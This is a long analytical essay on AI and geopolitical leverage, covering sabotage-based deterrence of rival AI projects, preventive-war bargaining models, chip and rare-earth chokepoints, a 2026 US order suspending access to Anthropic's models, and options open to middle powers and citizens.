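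The lack of a clear threshold is a more serious weakness. A nuclear attack is a distinct event, whereas an AI project becomes dangerous gradually. For example, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude grew quickly during 2026, but there was no obvious moment for a rival to act. Delaney notes that a state could exploit this by enlarging its data centres and training runs in small steps.

He gives two replies on MAIM's behalf. The first is that ambiguity can deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead NATO to shoot down an aircraft, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. The second is that a state can show where its limits are by starting with minor sabotage. The second reply is better, because NATO can at least see when an aircraft has crossed a border, while a government watching a rival's training run may not know whether anything has crossed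 a line.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project broke agreed limits, so no human inspector would learn the project's secrets. They call this idea speculative. If it worked, it would also help rivals avoid sabotaging data centres that only run consumer services.

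### Data centres as targets

A large data centre is hard to hide and protect. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nothing can currently defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. Cooling the machines would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be nearly impossible. An underground site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and rivals could sabotage it during the years of construction.

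Developers could instead spread their machines out. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, reports that the vast majority of AI chips, measured by performance, are in a fairly small number of large data centres. But advances in distributed training, which splits the training of one model among separate sites, could make these centres less important. Better methods also cut the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of somewhere between 3 and 60 each year. A saboteur would therefore have to find more sites every year, and disabling each one would matter less.

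The timing of an attack matters even more. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The trained parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Bombing a data centre can interrupt training, but once training is complete, the owner may already have copied the model elsewhere. The attack could still reduce how many copies the owner can run. Even an attack during training would mostly delay the project, since the government could take over the surviving chips and rebuild.

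Researchers disagree about whether data centres should be easier or harder to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify them, and compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, RAND's researchers recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, because an attack that would achieve little is less tempting.

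Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see inside. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to stop terrorists from stealing their models. A company would have to leave a way in for a foreign intelligence service while keeping out every criminal group, any of which might find the same opening.

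### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Hendrycks and colleagues expect cyberattacks to make physical strikes unnecessary. Training runs often fail on their own, so a saboteur can make an attack look like an ordinary fault and avoid a diplomatic crisis. This makes sabotage safer but weakens it as a deterrent. Coercion, in Schelling's sense, works only if the victim knows that someone is making a demand. A company that thinks it has a software fault will fix it and continue. Secret sabotage can delay a project, but to deter the next one, the saboteur must reveal enough for the victim to identify who was responsible, and the victim may then retaliate.

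Physical attacks would be far more dangerous. The Chinese missiles that can reach the American interior mostly carry nuclear warheads, so officers tracking one on radar could not be sure it was meant only for a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, which would save lives but not remove this uncertainty.

Delaney divides MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is if the ones before it are true. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at about 70 per cent. He gives a 60 per cent chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three claims hold is therefore about 25 per cent. Raising each estimate by ten percentage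 points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that MAIM can be more likely to fail than to work even if every step is plausible.

Sabotage therefore looks more like a way for a frightened state to gain time than a stable arrangement like mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves don't expect the standoff to last for decades, but they hope it would give states a reason to accept inspections. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack and proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead.

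### Why a declining state might fight

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains how such a war can begin even if both sides know each other's strength and would prefer a deal. The rising state can make concessions now, but its promises about how it will act once it is stronger are not credible, because it will then have the power and the motive to break them.

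Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 today and 400 later, and the rising state will eventually be able to take everything. If they fight now, the winner gets both amounts, and the declining state loses 10 by fighting. With a 30 per cent chance of winning, the declining state can expect 0.3 × 500 − 10, or 140, from war. The rising state can hand over at most 100 today, so the declining state fights. If the declining state had only a 20 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 90 from war, and peace would hold. It does better by fighting whenever its chance of winning is above 22 per cent.

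Both states could do better than fighting. If the rising state gave up 100 now and 45 later, the declining state would have 145 and the rising state 355. War is worth 140 to the declining state and at most 350 to the rising state. But nothing would force the rising state to hand over the 45 when the time came.

The example changes considerably if the declining state has something to protect it later, or if war is more costly.

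| Declining state's situation | Value of war now | Most it can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of winning, nothing later | 140 | 100 |
| 20% chance of winning, nothing later | 90 | 100 |
| 30% chance, but its nuclear forces will secure 60 later | 140 | 160 |
| 30% chance, but the rival's lead may not be decisive (even odds of keeping 200 later) | 140 | 200 |
| 30% chance, but war costs it 100 | 50 | 100 |

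Survivable nuclear weapons make preventive war less likely in two ways. They give the declining state reason to expect that it will keep something even after it falls behind, and if both sides have them, they make war far more destructive. A leading state that developed strong missile defences would weaken the first effect and might provoke the attack it feared.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a gloomier conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at most intellectual work. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff is safe as long as it can retaliate, but in the paper's model of a race to AGI, the winner dominates every rival completely, so waiting leaves a state unable to retaliate and does nothing to reduce the danger. That conclusion assumes that AGI would defeat nuclear deterrence, which Winter-Levy, Lalwani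 and Coates dispute.

Uncertainty usually favours peace. According to Patell and Guest, America's adversaries may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use it to destroy them. Any of these doubts makes waiting less frightening, and the United States could try to strengthen the last by binding itself not to use an advantage this way. But an aggressive government may later replace a friendly one. In their model, the weaker state stays at peace only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the loss from war divided by the loss from being dominated. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, the weaker state attacks when that chance is above 10 per cent.

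### How likely is a preventive war?

In the most detailed assessment, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) judged the probability of preventive war over AI low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly.

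According to Clark's summary of the research, the risk of a preventive attack depends on how large a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk is highest if they believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever builds it first will stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, states that are behind can expect to catch up and have less reason to attack.

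The finding about monopolies makes sense because a leader whose rivals are about to catch up is also a declining state. It has less to fear than the state that is behind, but a much better chance of winning a war. Suppose the leader holds all 100 units of value available today and expects to keep half of the 400 available later, so that peace is worth 300. If it has an 80 per cent chance of winning all 500 and would lose 10 in the fighting, war is worth 390. If nuclear retaliation raised those losses above 100, the leader too would do better by keeping the peace.

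History provides some support for the low estimate. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly. In the early 1960s it seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, but it did not attack before China tested its first bomb in 1964. Neither case shows what a government would do if it expected to lose everything within months. Weisiger thinks preventive war over AI should be unlikely if leaders recognise that being first would bring only limited military gains. His argument gives less reason to expect restraint if leaders believe the developers who predict larger gains.

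RAND's low estimate and Delaney's 25 per cent are compatible, because his figure includes cyberattacks and other sabotage that never lead to war.

### States without nuclear weapons

More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, but they are safer from nuclear threats than this imbalance suggests. *Out of the Loop Again* explains that a nuclear state's threats against them may not be credible, because carrying out a threat would do the nuclear state so much political, economic and social harm, and because some leaders would refuse on moral grounds. Weisiger adds that nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, and he doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would let a state win its everyday disputes.

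An AI leader could coerce countries that lack nuclear weapons with drones, cyberattacks or a blockade, without using nuclear weapons itself or risking nuclear retaliation. Many of these countries rely on a nuclear ally, but for Japan, South Korea and much of Europe that ally is the United States, which is also the most likely AI leader. An American guarantee against China or Russia does not protect them from American pressure.

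They could try to build their own nuclear weapons, but this takes years and can provoke the kind of attack Powell's theory describes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

A state does not need nuclear weapons to damage nearby data centres that AI depends on. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. However, these sites ran ordinary cloud services, and the largest American data centres for training AI are thousands of kilometres from any hostile country. A weaker state would have to rely on hackers, disloyal employees or agents on the ground to damage them.

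Hacking is becoming cheap enough for poor states to attempt, but retaliation could still ruin them. In the bargaining example at the start, the weak side's threat was valuable because it would lose only 5 by carrying it out. A country with no nuclear force to limit the response could lose its government if it openly sabotaged an American or Chinese AI project, so its threat to do so would be believable mainly if its rulers expected to fall anyway.

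## Supply chains and access to models as leverage

Countries that can't threaten an AI leader with war may still supply something the leader needs. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of those chips, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. The United States has similar leverage over everyone who relies on American models, which it used in June 2026.

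### Hubs that can cut off and watch

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) explains how economic networks give some states power over others. Newcomers to a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can deny rivals access (the "chokepoint effect") and monitor what passes through (the "panopticon effect").

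One of their examples was SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the hub in AI is a handful of products and the cloud services that run them. American technology companies already restrict access to other services at their government's request. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how the satellite company Planet Labs withheld images of Iran and the surrounding war zone because the White House asked it to. AI companies can also monitor how customers use their models. Anthropic keeps the data of people who use its Fable 5 model for 30 days to detect misuse, so it has a record of what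 foreign companies and ministries have recently asked.

### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic's most capable models were Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, and Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. Anthropic had just extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026).

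On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company about a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) that essentially meant asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, replied that other public models could find the same flaws and that no developer could release a new model if this were the standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models,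 but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order also stretched export law. In three earlier opinions, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside its export controls, and a bill to extend them to remote access was still before Congress. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

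G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days later. President Macron discussed giving allies access through "trusted partners" with them and with technology executives, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The European Union negotiated with the White House because Anthropic had no power to restore access, The Next Web (2026) reports.

The US government relented in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day but released it to only about 20 government-approved organisations. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, whereas Winter-Levy and his co-authors write that the government barred a public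 release.

On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. The department later dropped its restrictions on OpenAI too. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. None of the conditions gave allies any assurance about future access.

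Pressure from inside the United States may have mattered more than the allies' complaints. More than 170 technology executives warned in an open letter that the order deprived defenders of their best tools against hackers, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. American customers had lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreigners. If companies learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and fewer Americans would have a reason to object.

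European politicians called the order proof that Washington had a "kill switch". Christakis disagreed in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the government may have had a real security concern and that nobody should read the order as a deliberate move against allies. He may well be right about the motive. But a hospital in an allied country that loses its model is no better off if the order was aimed at someone else, and republican political theorists would say that Washington dominates its allies as long as it can do this again.

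### The rules at the end of 2026

No American export rule specifically for AI models was in force in December 2026. The Biden administration had created one in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, covering the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It formally removed most of the rule, including the category for model parameters, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The laws behind the June order remain, so the government could still send a company another letter. A separate executive order from June set up a voluntary system in which developers show their models to the government before release.

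The November rule is much stricter about chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of processing performance, about as much as 760 Nvidia H100 chips provide. The limit also applies to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence too.

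The rule uses both of Farrell and Newman's effects. It denies Chinese companies access to chips, and exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers. It also weakens the countries that host those data centres, because a Malaysian operator that cannot freely rent its machines to Chinese companies has a worse alternative when it bargains with American ones.

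### What a threat to stop supplies is worth

Under the bargaining rule given at the start, a threat is worth half the difference between the harm that carrying it out would do to the other side and the harm it would do to the party making it. A supplier with a monopoly may therefore have little leverage if it would lose as much as its customer by stopping deliveries. The replacement times in the table are rough estimates, since nobody has had to replace most of these suppliers quickly.

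| What the supplier could withhold | Supplier's share | Time to replace it | Supplier's own loss | Has a threat worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML of the Netherlands: all | A decade or more | Its most advanced business, and probably American parts | Only in the service of American policy against China |
| The most advanced chips | TSMC of Taiwan: about 90% | Three to five years for part of it | About three quarters of TSMC's revenue, and perhaps American protection | Against South Africa, which offered talks |
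| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea: about 80% | Two to four years | Their most profitable product, and perhaps American protection | No known attempt |
| Refined rare earths and magnets | China: about 90% | Several years | Exports worth a few billion dollars | Yes, in 2025 |
| Access to a rich market | European Union: about a sixth of world output | No equivalent available | Its own users lose good models | Canada's attempt to tax American technology companies failed |
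| Sites and power for data centres | Small for any one host | One to three years | Rent, investment and access to models | No known attempt |

The Dutch company ASML took more than 20 years to develop a reliable way of printing chips with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese engineers had built a working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine by early 2025, according to Reuters, but it had not yet made usable chips. The Dutch government has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019 because Washington asked it to. The Netherlands would find it much harder to use ASML's monopoly against the United States. ASML makes its light sources in San Diego, where American export controls apply. Most of its machines also go to Taiwan and South Korea, so an embargo would hurt those countries before it slowed American AI, and machines already installed would keep working until they needed parts.

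Taiwan has the strongest position in the supply chain but is probably the country least able to use it. In September 2025 it restricted chip exports to South Africa, which was trying to move Taiwan's representative office out of the capital. Taiwan suspended the restrictions two days later, when South Africa offered talks. It cannot treat the United States this way, because it relies on American weapons and support against China.

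South Korea is in a similar position. Its companies make high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and the only other large supplier is the American company Micron. About 28,500 American soldiers help defend South Korea against the North. Its experience as a customer suggests that this kind of leverage works slowly. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of three chemicals that Korean chipmakers needed, during a dispute over forced labour in the Second World War. The chipmakers found other suppliers for some of them. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after a new Korean president had offered to compensate the victims from a Korean fund, though he also had other reasons to want better relations with Japan.

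### China's rare earths

China has used a chokepoint against the United States more successfully than anyone else. The chokepoint was its supply of rare earths, metals used in the strongest magnets, which carmakers, weapons manufacturers and robot builders need. In April 2025 China responded to new American tariffs by requiring licences to export seven of these metals and the magnets made from them. Its magnet exports fell by about three quarters within two months, and Ford briefly closed a factory in Chicago. In June the United States agreed to lift its restrictions on selling chip-design software, ethane and aircraft engine parts to China.

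On 9 October 2025 China tightened its export controls on rare earths. From December, foreign companies would need its permission to export products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. China would review sales for advanced chips and military AI case by case. President Trump threatened an extra tariff of 100 per cent, but three weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year. The United States dropped the threatened tariff, cut another from 20 to 10 per cent and suspended for a year a new rule that had extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies.

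The suspension of the blacklist rule is China's clearest gain, because the tariff cut was officially a reward for Chinese action against fentanyl. China did not obtain Nvidia's newest chips in the deal, and its April licensing rules stayed in place.

The threat worked because China would lose little by carrying it out. Its magnet exports were worth about $3 billion in 2024, less than a thousandth of all its exports, but a missing magnet can stop a production line that makes cars worth far more. China could also withstand American retaliation, which few middle powers could do. A product does not have to be advanced to give a country leverage. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company that makes simple chips, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. European carmakers began to run short, and in November 2025 the Dutch government suspended its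 order.

### Markets, sites and power

A country can also refuse to buy access to AI models. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, so foreign customers matter to its income. But a government that shuts out a leading model also deprives its own companies and hospitals of it. American AI companies can also ask Washington for help. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies. Canada, which sends about three quarters of its exports to the United States, abandoned the tax within days. The European Union depends less on the American market, and in 2023 it adopted a law that lets it restrict market access for countries that try to coerce it.

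Governments that offer land and electricity for data centres may gain more leverage as Americans become less willing to have data centres nearby. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months. A host government can cut the power or seize the machines, which would still run open-weight models. But the owner could delete its own models before a seizure and stop sending new chips. Hosts have the most leverage before the data centre is finished, when the developer needs electricity soon and has not found another site.

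### Plans for middle powers

In *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, policy researcher Anton Leicht advises middle powers to hold bottlenecks that the AI leader cannot easily do without. He thinks ordinary trade would protect them well enough if AI remained mainly a civilian technology, because both sides would profit. But if middle powers come to need advanced AI to defend themselves, and the leading states guard it as a military secret, the middle powers will need to offer something of strategic value.

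*Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* outlines a more ambitious option, in which a coalition builds its own frontier models through an independent company and accepts the cost as it would for a warplane, without expecting a profit. The United States might respond with tariffs, less intelligence sharing or a ban on selling Nvidia chips to the project. The coalition would then threaten to slow deliveries of ASML's machines. It would be making this threat at the most dangerous moment, because it would still need American chips and would have no frontier model of its own.

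Leicht and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, put more weight on using AI well. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* argues that middle powers have working economies and bureaucracies to transform, and don't need to win the race to build AI, which they were never going to win. This is persuasive as a route to prosperity, and Ding's history of earlier technologies supports it, but it does not by itself provide leverage.

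Davidson thinks adoption does provide some. In *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, he proposes that democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea begin by exploiting America's need for allies against China. They would help the United States win, and insist on continued access to its best AI and military technology in return. If Washington refused, they could threaten to work with China instead. Forethought lists three ways to make a cut-off more costly:

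- Host secure data centres for frontier developers in exchange for guaranteed access.
- Use so much frontier AI that its developers can't afford to lose the business.
- Buy large stakes in the developers once they sell shares to the public.

The second idea can backfire. Suppose a country pays a developer 10 for a service worth 30 to its economy, and the developer makes a profit of 4. A cut-off then costs the country 20 and the developer 4. If the country triples its use, a cut-off costs it 60 and the developer 12, so the developer's advantage grows from 16 to 48. Adoption strengthens a customer's position only if the customer also keeps a good alternative ready, such as an open-weight model its staff already know how to run. How good that alternative is depends on the frontier premium.

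The threat to turn to China has a similar weakness. It would worry Washington as long as the AI race was close, but China could offer only its own models and chips, and it could then cut off its new partner just as the United States could have. A country that relied on American protection might also lose it before China had delivered anything.

Other governments want sovereign AI so that they don't have to depend on an AI superpower. According to Chatham House, a country that allies itself with one gets the best technology quickly and cheaply, but may have to adopt the superpower's rules and values, and has little room to act if the superpower's priorities change. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most states could run a model on machines they own and keep control of their data, but few could train a frontier model, because the cost of training one multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. They also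 warn that countries relying on Chinese open-weight models are vulnerable if Beijing decides to stop publishing new ones.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

Winter-Levy and his co-authors argue that the best plan depends on how fast AI improves and how large the frontier premium is. These two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
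| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds AI that others cannot copy. American developers learn to prevent distillation, export controls keep China short of chips, and the American lead over China grows. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models, and only some countries have them. Middle powers need a place in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off. If the best models have only a small advantage, a country that loses access can use a cheaper model, and its success depends more on how it uses AI.

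The analysis concludes that chokepoints are valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. It cites Taiwan, which would be worse off today if it had not invested in semiconductors in the early 1980s. Taiwan's example also shows that a chokepoint can take a long time to build. A country without one in 2026 may not have time to build it if AI progress is as fast as Chokepoint World assumes.

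A country may also be in two of these worlds at once. Open-weight models lag much further behind in difficult hacking than in everyday coding, so a cut-off might do little harm to a government's tax office but seriously weaken its cyber defences.

### Coalitions

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep some real choice. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the European Union, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and Australia share the cost of frontier research. It suggests betting on new approaches, such as AI for robots, in case current methods reach their limits. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* prefers smaller groups, such as India, France and Japan, that could credibly threaten to switch to open-weight models and non-American chip designs. It compares them to Airbus,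 the European aircraft maker that broke an American monopoly, though Airbus did not deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, 33 years after its founding.

The most substantial existing coalition is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in 2025 to secure supply chains for AI and reduce dependence on China. Japan and South Korea belong to it, and Norway joined in May 2026, hoping for better access to advanced supply chains, according to Reuters' *Norway joins US-led effort to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Members gain some protection against another Chinese embargo. But the more their industries depend on an American-led system, the more they would lose by using their own chokepoints against Washington. China proposed a rival body, the World AI Cooperation Organisation, in July 2025 and offered to host it in Shanghai. It could give poorer countries access to Chinese technology,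 but like Pax Silica, it is unlikely to restrain the country behind it.

Middle powers have also begun to cooperate without either superpower. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) followed a meeting of the two countries' ministers in February, and Norway and Finland led a further joint statement in October. Such statements give the signatories leverage only if they agree on what they would withhold and who would compensate the country that suffers most. Without compensation, the Netherlands would bear most of the cost of an embargo on lithography machines while its partners shared the benefit. The same free-rider problem weakens military balancing.

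### The charge of vassalage

The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure, objected in October 2026 that this kind of leverage is vassalage. Her objection fits Davidson's plan best, because he wants allies to help the United States win and then rely on it to share the rewards. A country that specialises in what the American AI industry needs may become richer and harder to replace, but the US government still decides what that industry builds and who may use it.

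A defender of such leverage can reply that a country with a chokepoint, unlike a vassal, controls something the stronger state needs and can refuse to supply it. Independent infrastructure also takes years to build, and a country needs some protection in the meantime. This reply has some merit, but the Dutch had a complete monopoly in 2019 and still gave way to Washington over sales to China. A chokepoint makes a country less of a vassal only if its government could withstand the consequences of using it, which requires other suppliers, other customers and ideally another source of military protection. Europe would have to build some of what Caffarra wants before its existing leverage was worth much.

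### Why this leverage may expire

A threat to stop supplies loses value as the customer develops a substitute. Suppose a cut-off would cost the customer 10 a year until it had a substitute, and cost the supplier a total of 20 in lost sales. If the substitute is five years away, the customer would lose 50, and the threat is worth 15 to the supplier, half the difference between their losses. If the substitute is only two years away, the customer would lose 20, the same as the supplier, and the threat is worth nothing.

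The United States has already started to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers of chips and rare earths. TSMC began building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and was mass-producing advanced chips there by the end of 2024. In a trade deal of January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Washington lowered its tariff on Taiwanese goods. Taiwan used its leverage to get the lower tariff, but each new factory in the United States reduces that leverage. The US government has also bought a stake in the rare earth company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price, so that China cannot bankrupt it by selling cheaply.

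Replacing a supplier can still be slow. China held up rare earth shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, when Japan bought about 90 per cent of its supply from China. After more than a decade of trying to reduce that share, Japan still bought about 60 per cent from China.

Advanced AI could shorten these delays by helping engineers design new machines and materials. In the example, cutting the time to a replacement from five years to two and a half would reduce the value of the supplier's threat from 15 to 2.5. The supplier might not notice this until it made the threat and the customer refused. Building factories, opening mines and training staff would still take time, so chokepoints that depend on physical production should last longer than those that depend mainly on knowledge.

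America's own leverage could expire in the same way. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI to GPS. Europe spent billions on a rival system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it access to GPS, even though it never did. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, smuggling and weak enforcement have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* claims that the June order led European and Asian customers to look for less erratic suppliers, though it is unclear how many have switched.

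A middle power whose leverage is shrinking has reason to trade it soon for something that is hard to take back. A promise of future access is a poor choice, because Washington could break it once the leverage had gone. Data centres on its own soil, or a copy of a frontier model it could run itself, would be worth more. But even a copy loses value quickly. At the recent pace of improvement in AI hacking ability, a year-old model can handle hacking tasks less than a quarter as long as the newest models can, so the country would have to bargain again with less to offer.

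## What citizens, workers, soldiers and companies can still refuse

Even a government that needed nothing from other countries would need people at home to run its power stations, pay its taxes, fight its wars and carry out its orders. They can refuse to do any of this. Companies can refuse too, as Anthropic did in 2026 when the Pentagon demanded its models without restrictions. A refusal works only while the government has no easy way around it, and advanced AI might provide one.

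### Workers, taxpayers and soldiers

In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept most flights running. In January 2019, on the 35th day of a government shutdown, about ten controllers called in sick. Flights into New York's LaGuardia airport stopped for a time, and President Trump agreed to reopen the government that afternoon. He had other reasons to give way, but a few absent workers had more effect than thousands of strikers had in 1981 because nobody was ready to replace them. If AI could direct aircraft, the government would always have a replacement ready.

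Rulers also need people's money. Charles I governed England without a parliament for 11 years, until a war with Scotland forced him to summon one in 1640 to raise taxes. In the United States today, individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of federal revenue, so the government loses money when people lose their jobs.

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to parliament, many of them moved slowly and avoided violence. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, which ended within hours. But a single refusal may achieve nothing. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, so the government replaced him and sent the troops anyway.

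### When the threat of revolt wins concessions

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, sets out when rulers have to make concessions. In their model, a rich elite governs a poorer majority. The majority can revolt and take over the whole economy, but the fighting destroys part of it. The majority gains if the elite's share of income is larger than the share of the economy that the fighting would destroy.

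Suppose total income is 100, of which the elite gets 60 and the majority 40. A revolt would destroy 30 and leave the majority with the remaining 70, so the elite must offer the majority at least 30 more to prevent one. If the revolt might fail and leave the majority with nothing, it is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 57 per cent (40/70).

AI could change both what the majority would lose by revolting and its chance of success. If automation raised the elite's share to 80, the majority would have only 20 to lose, and a 29 per cent chance of success would be enough to make revolt worthwhile. Automation that impoverishes people therefore makes revolt more attractive. But if AI surveillance and machine police cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, revolting would be worth only 7, and the elite could let the majority's income fall almost to 7 without provoking a revolt.

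Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why rulers might give people the vote instead of money. Crowds can threaten a government only occasionally, and the government can break its promises once they go home. In the example, a successful revolt would bring the majority an extra 30 every year, or 300 over ten years. During one year of crisis, the elite could hand over at most its entire income of 60. A promise of later payments is worth little unless the majority gets the power to enforce it, which elections provide. The same kind of commitment problem can lead a declining state to start a preventive war.

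British history offers some support. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind the Reform Act of 1832, told Parliament that he wanted reform so that revolution would be unnecessary. In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that constituencies near the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 became more likely to elect supporters of reform.

The vote protects the majority only while the elite cannot easily take it away. In the model, the elite tolerates democracy if it would lose more from a coup than from the taxes that voters impose. AI could reduce the losses from a coup, so even an old democracy might become less secure.

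### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Military service once gave ordinary people a strong claim on the rich. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), by Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, compares 20 countries over two centuries and finds that extending the vote did little by itself to raise taxes on the rich, while the mass armies of the world wars raised them a great deal. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their rates much less.

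Scheve and Stasavage attribute this mainly to an argument about fairness. Many people thought that if the state conscripted young men, it should conscript wealth as well. That argument depends on the soldiers' sacrifice rather than on any threat they made, and it would lose its force if machines did the fighting.

Much of this leverage disappeared before AI could affect it. In a 2014 article with Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage argued that railways had made mass armies practical and that precision weapons later made them less useful. The United States ended conscription in 1973. The change is not complete, since both sides in the war in Ukraine use enormous numbers of drones and still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

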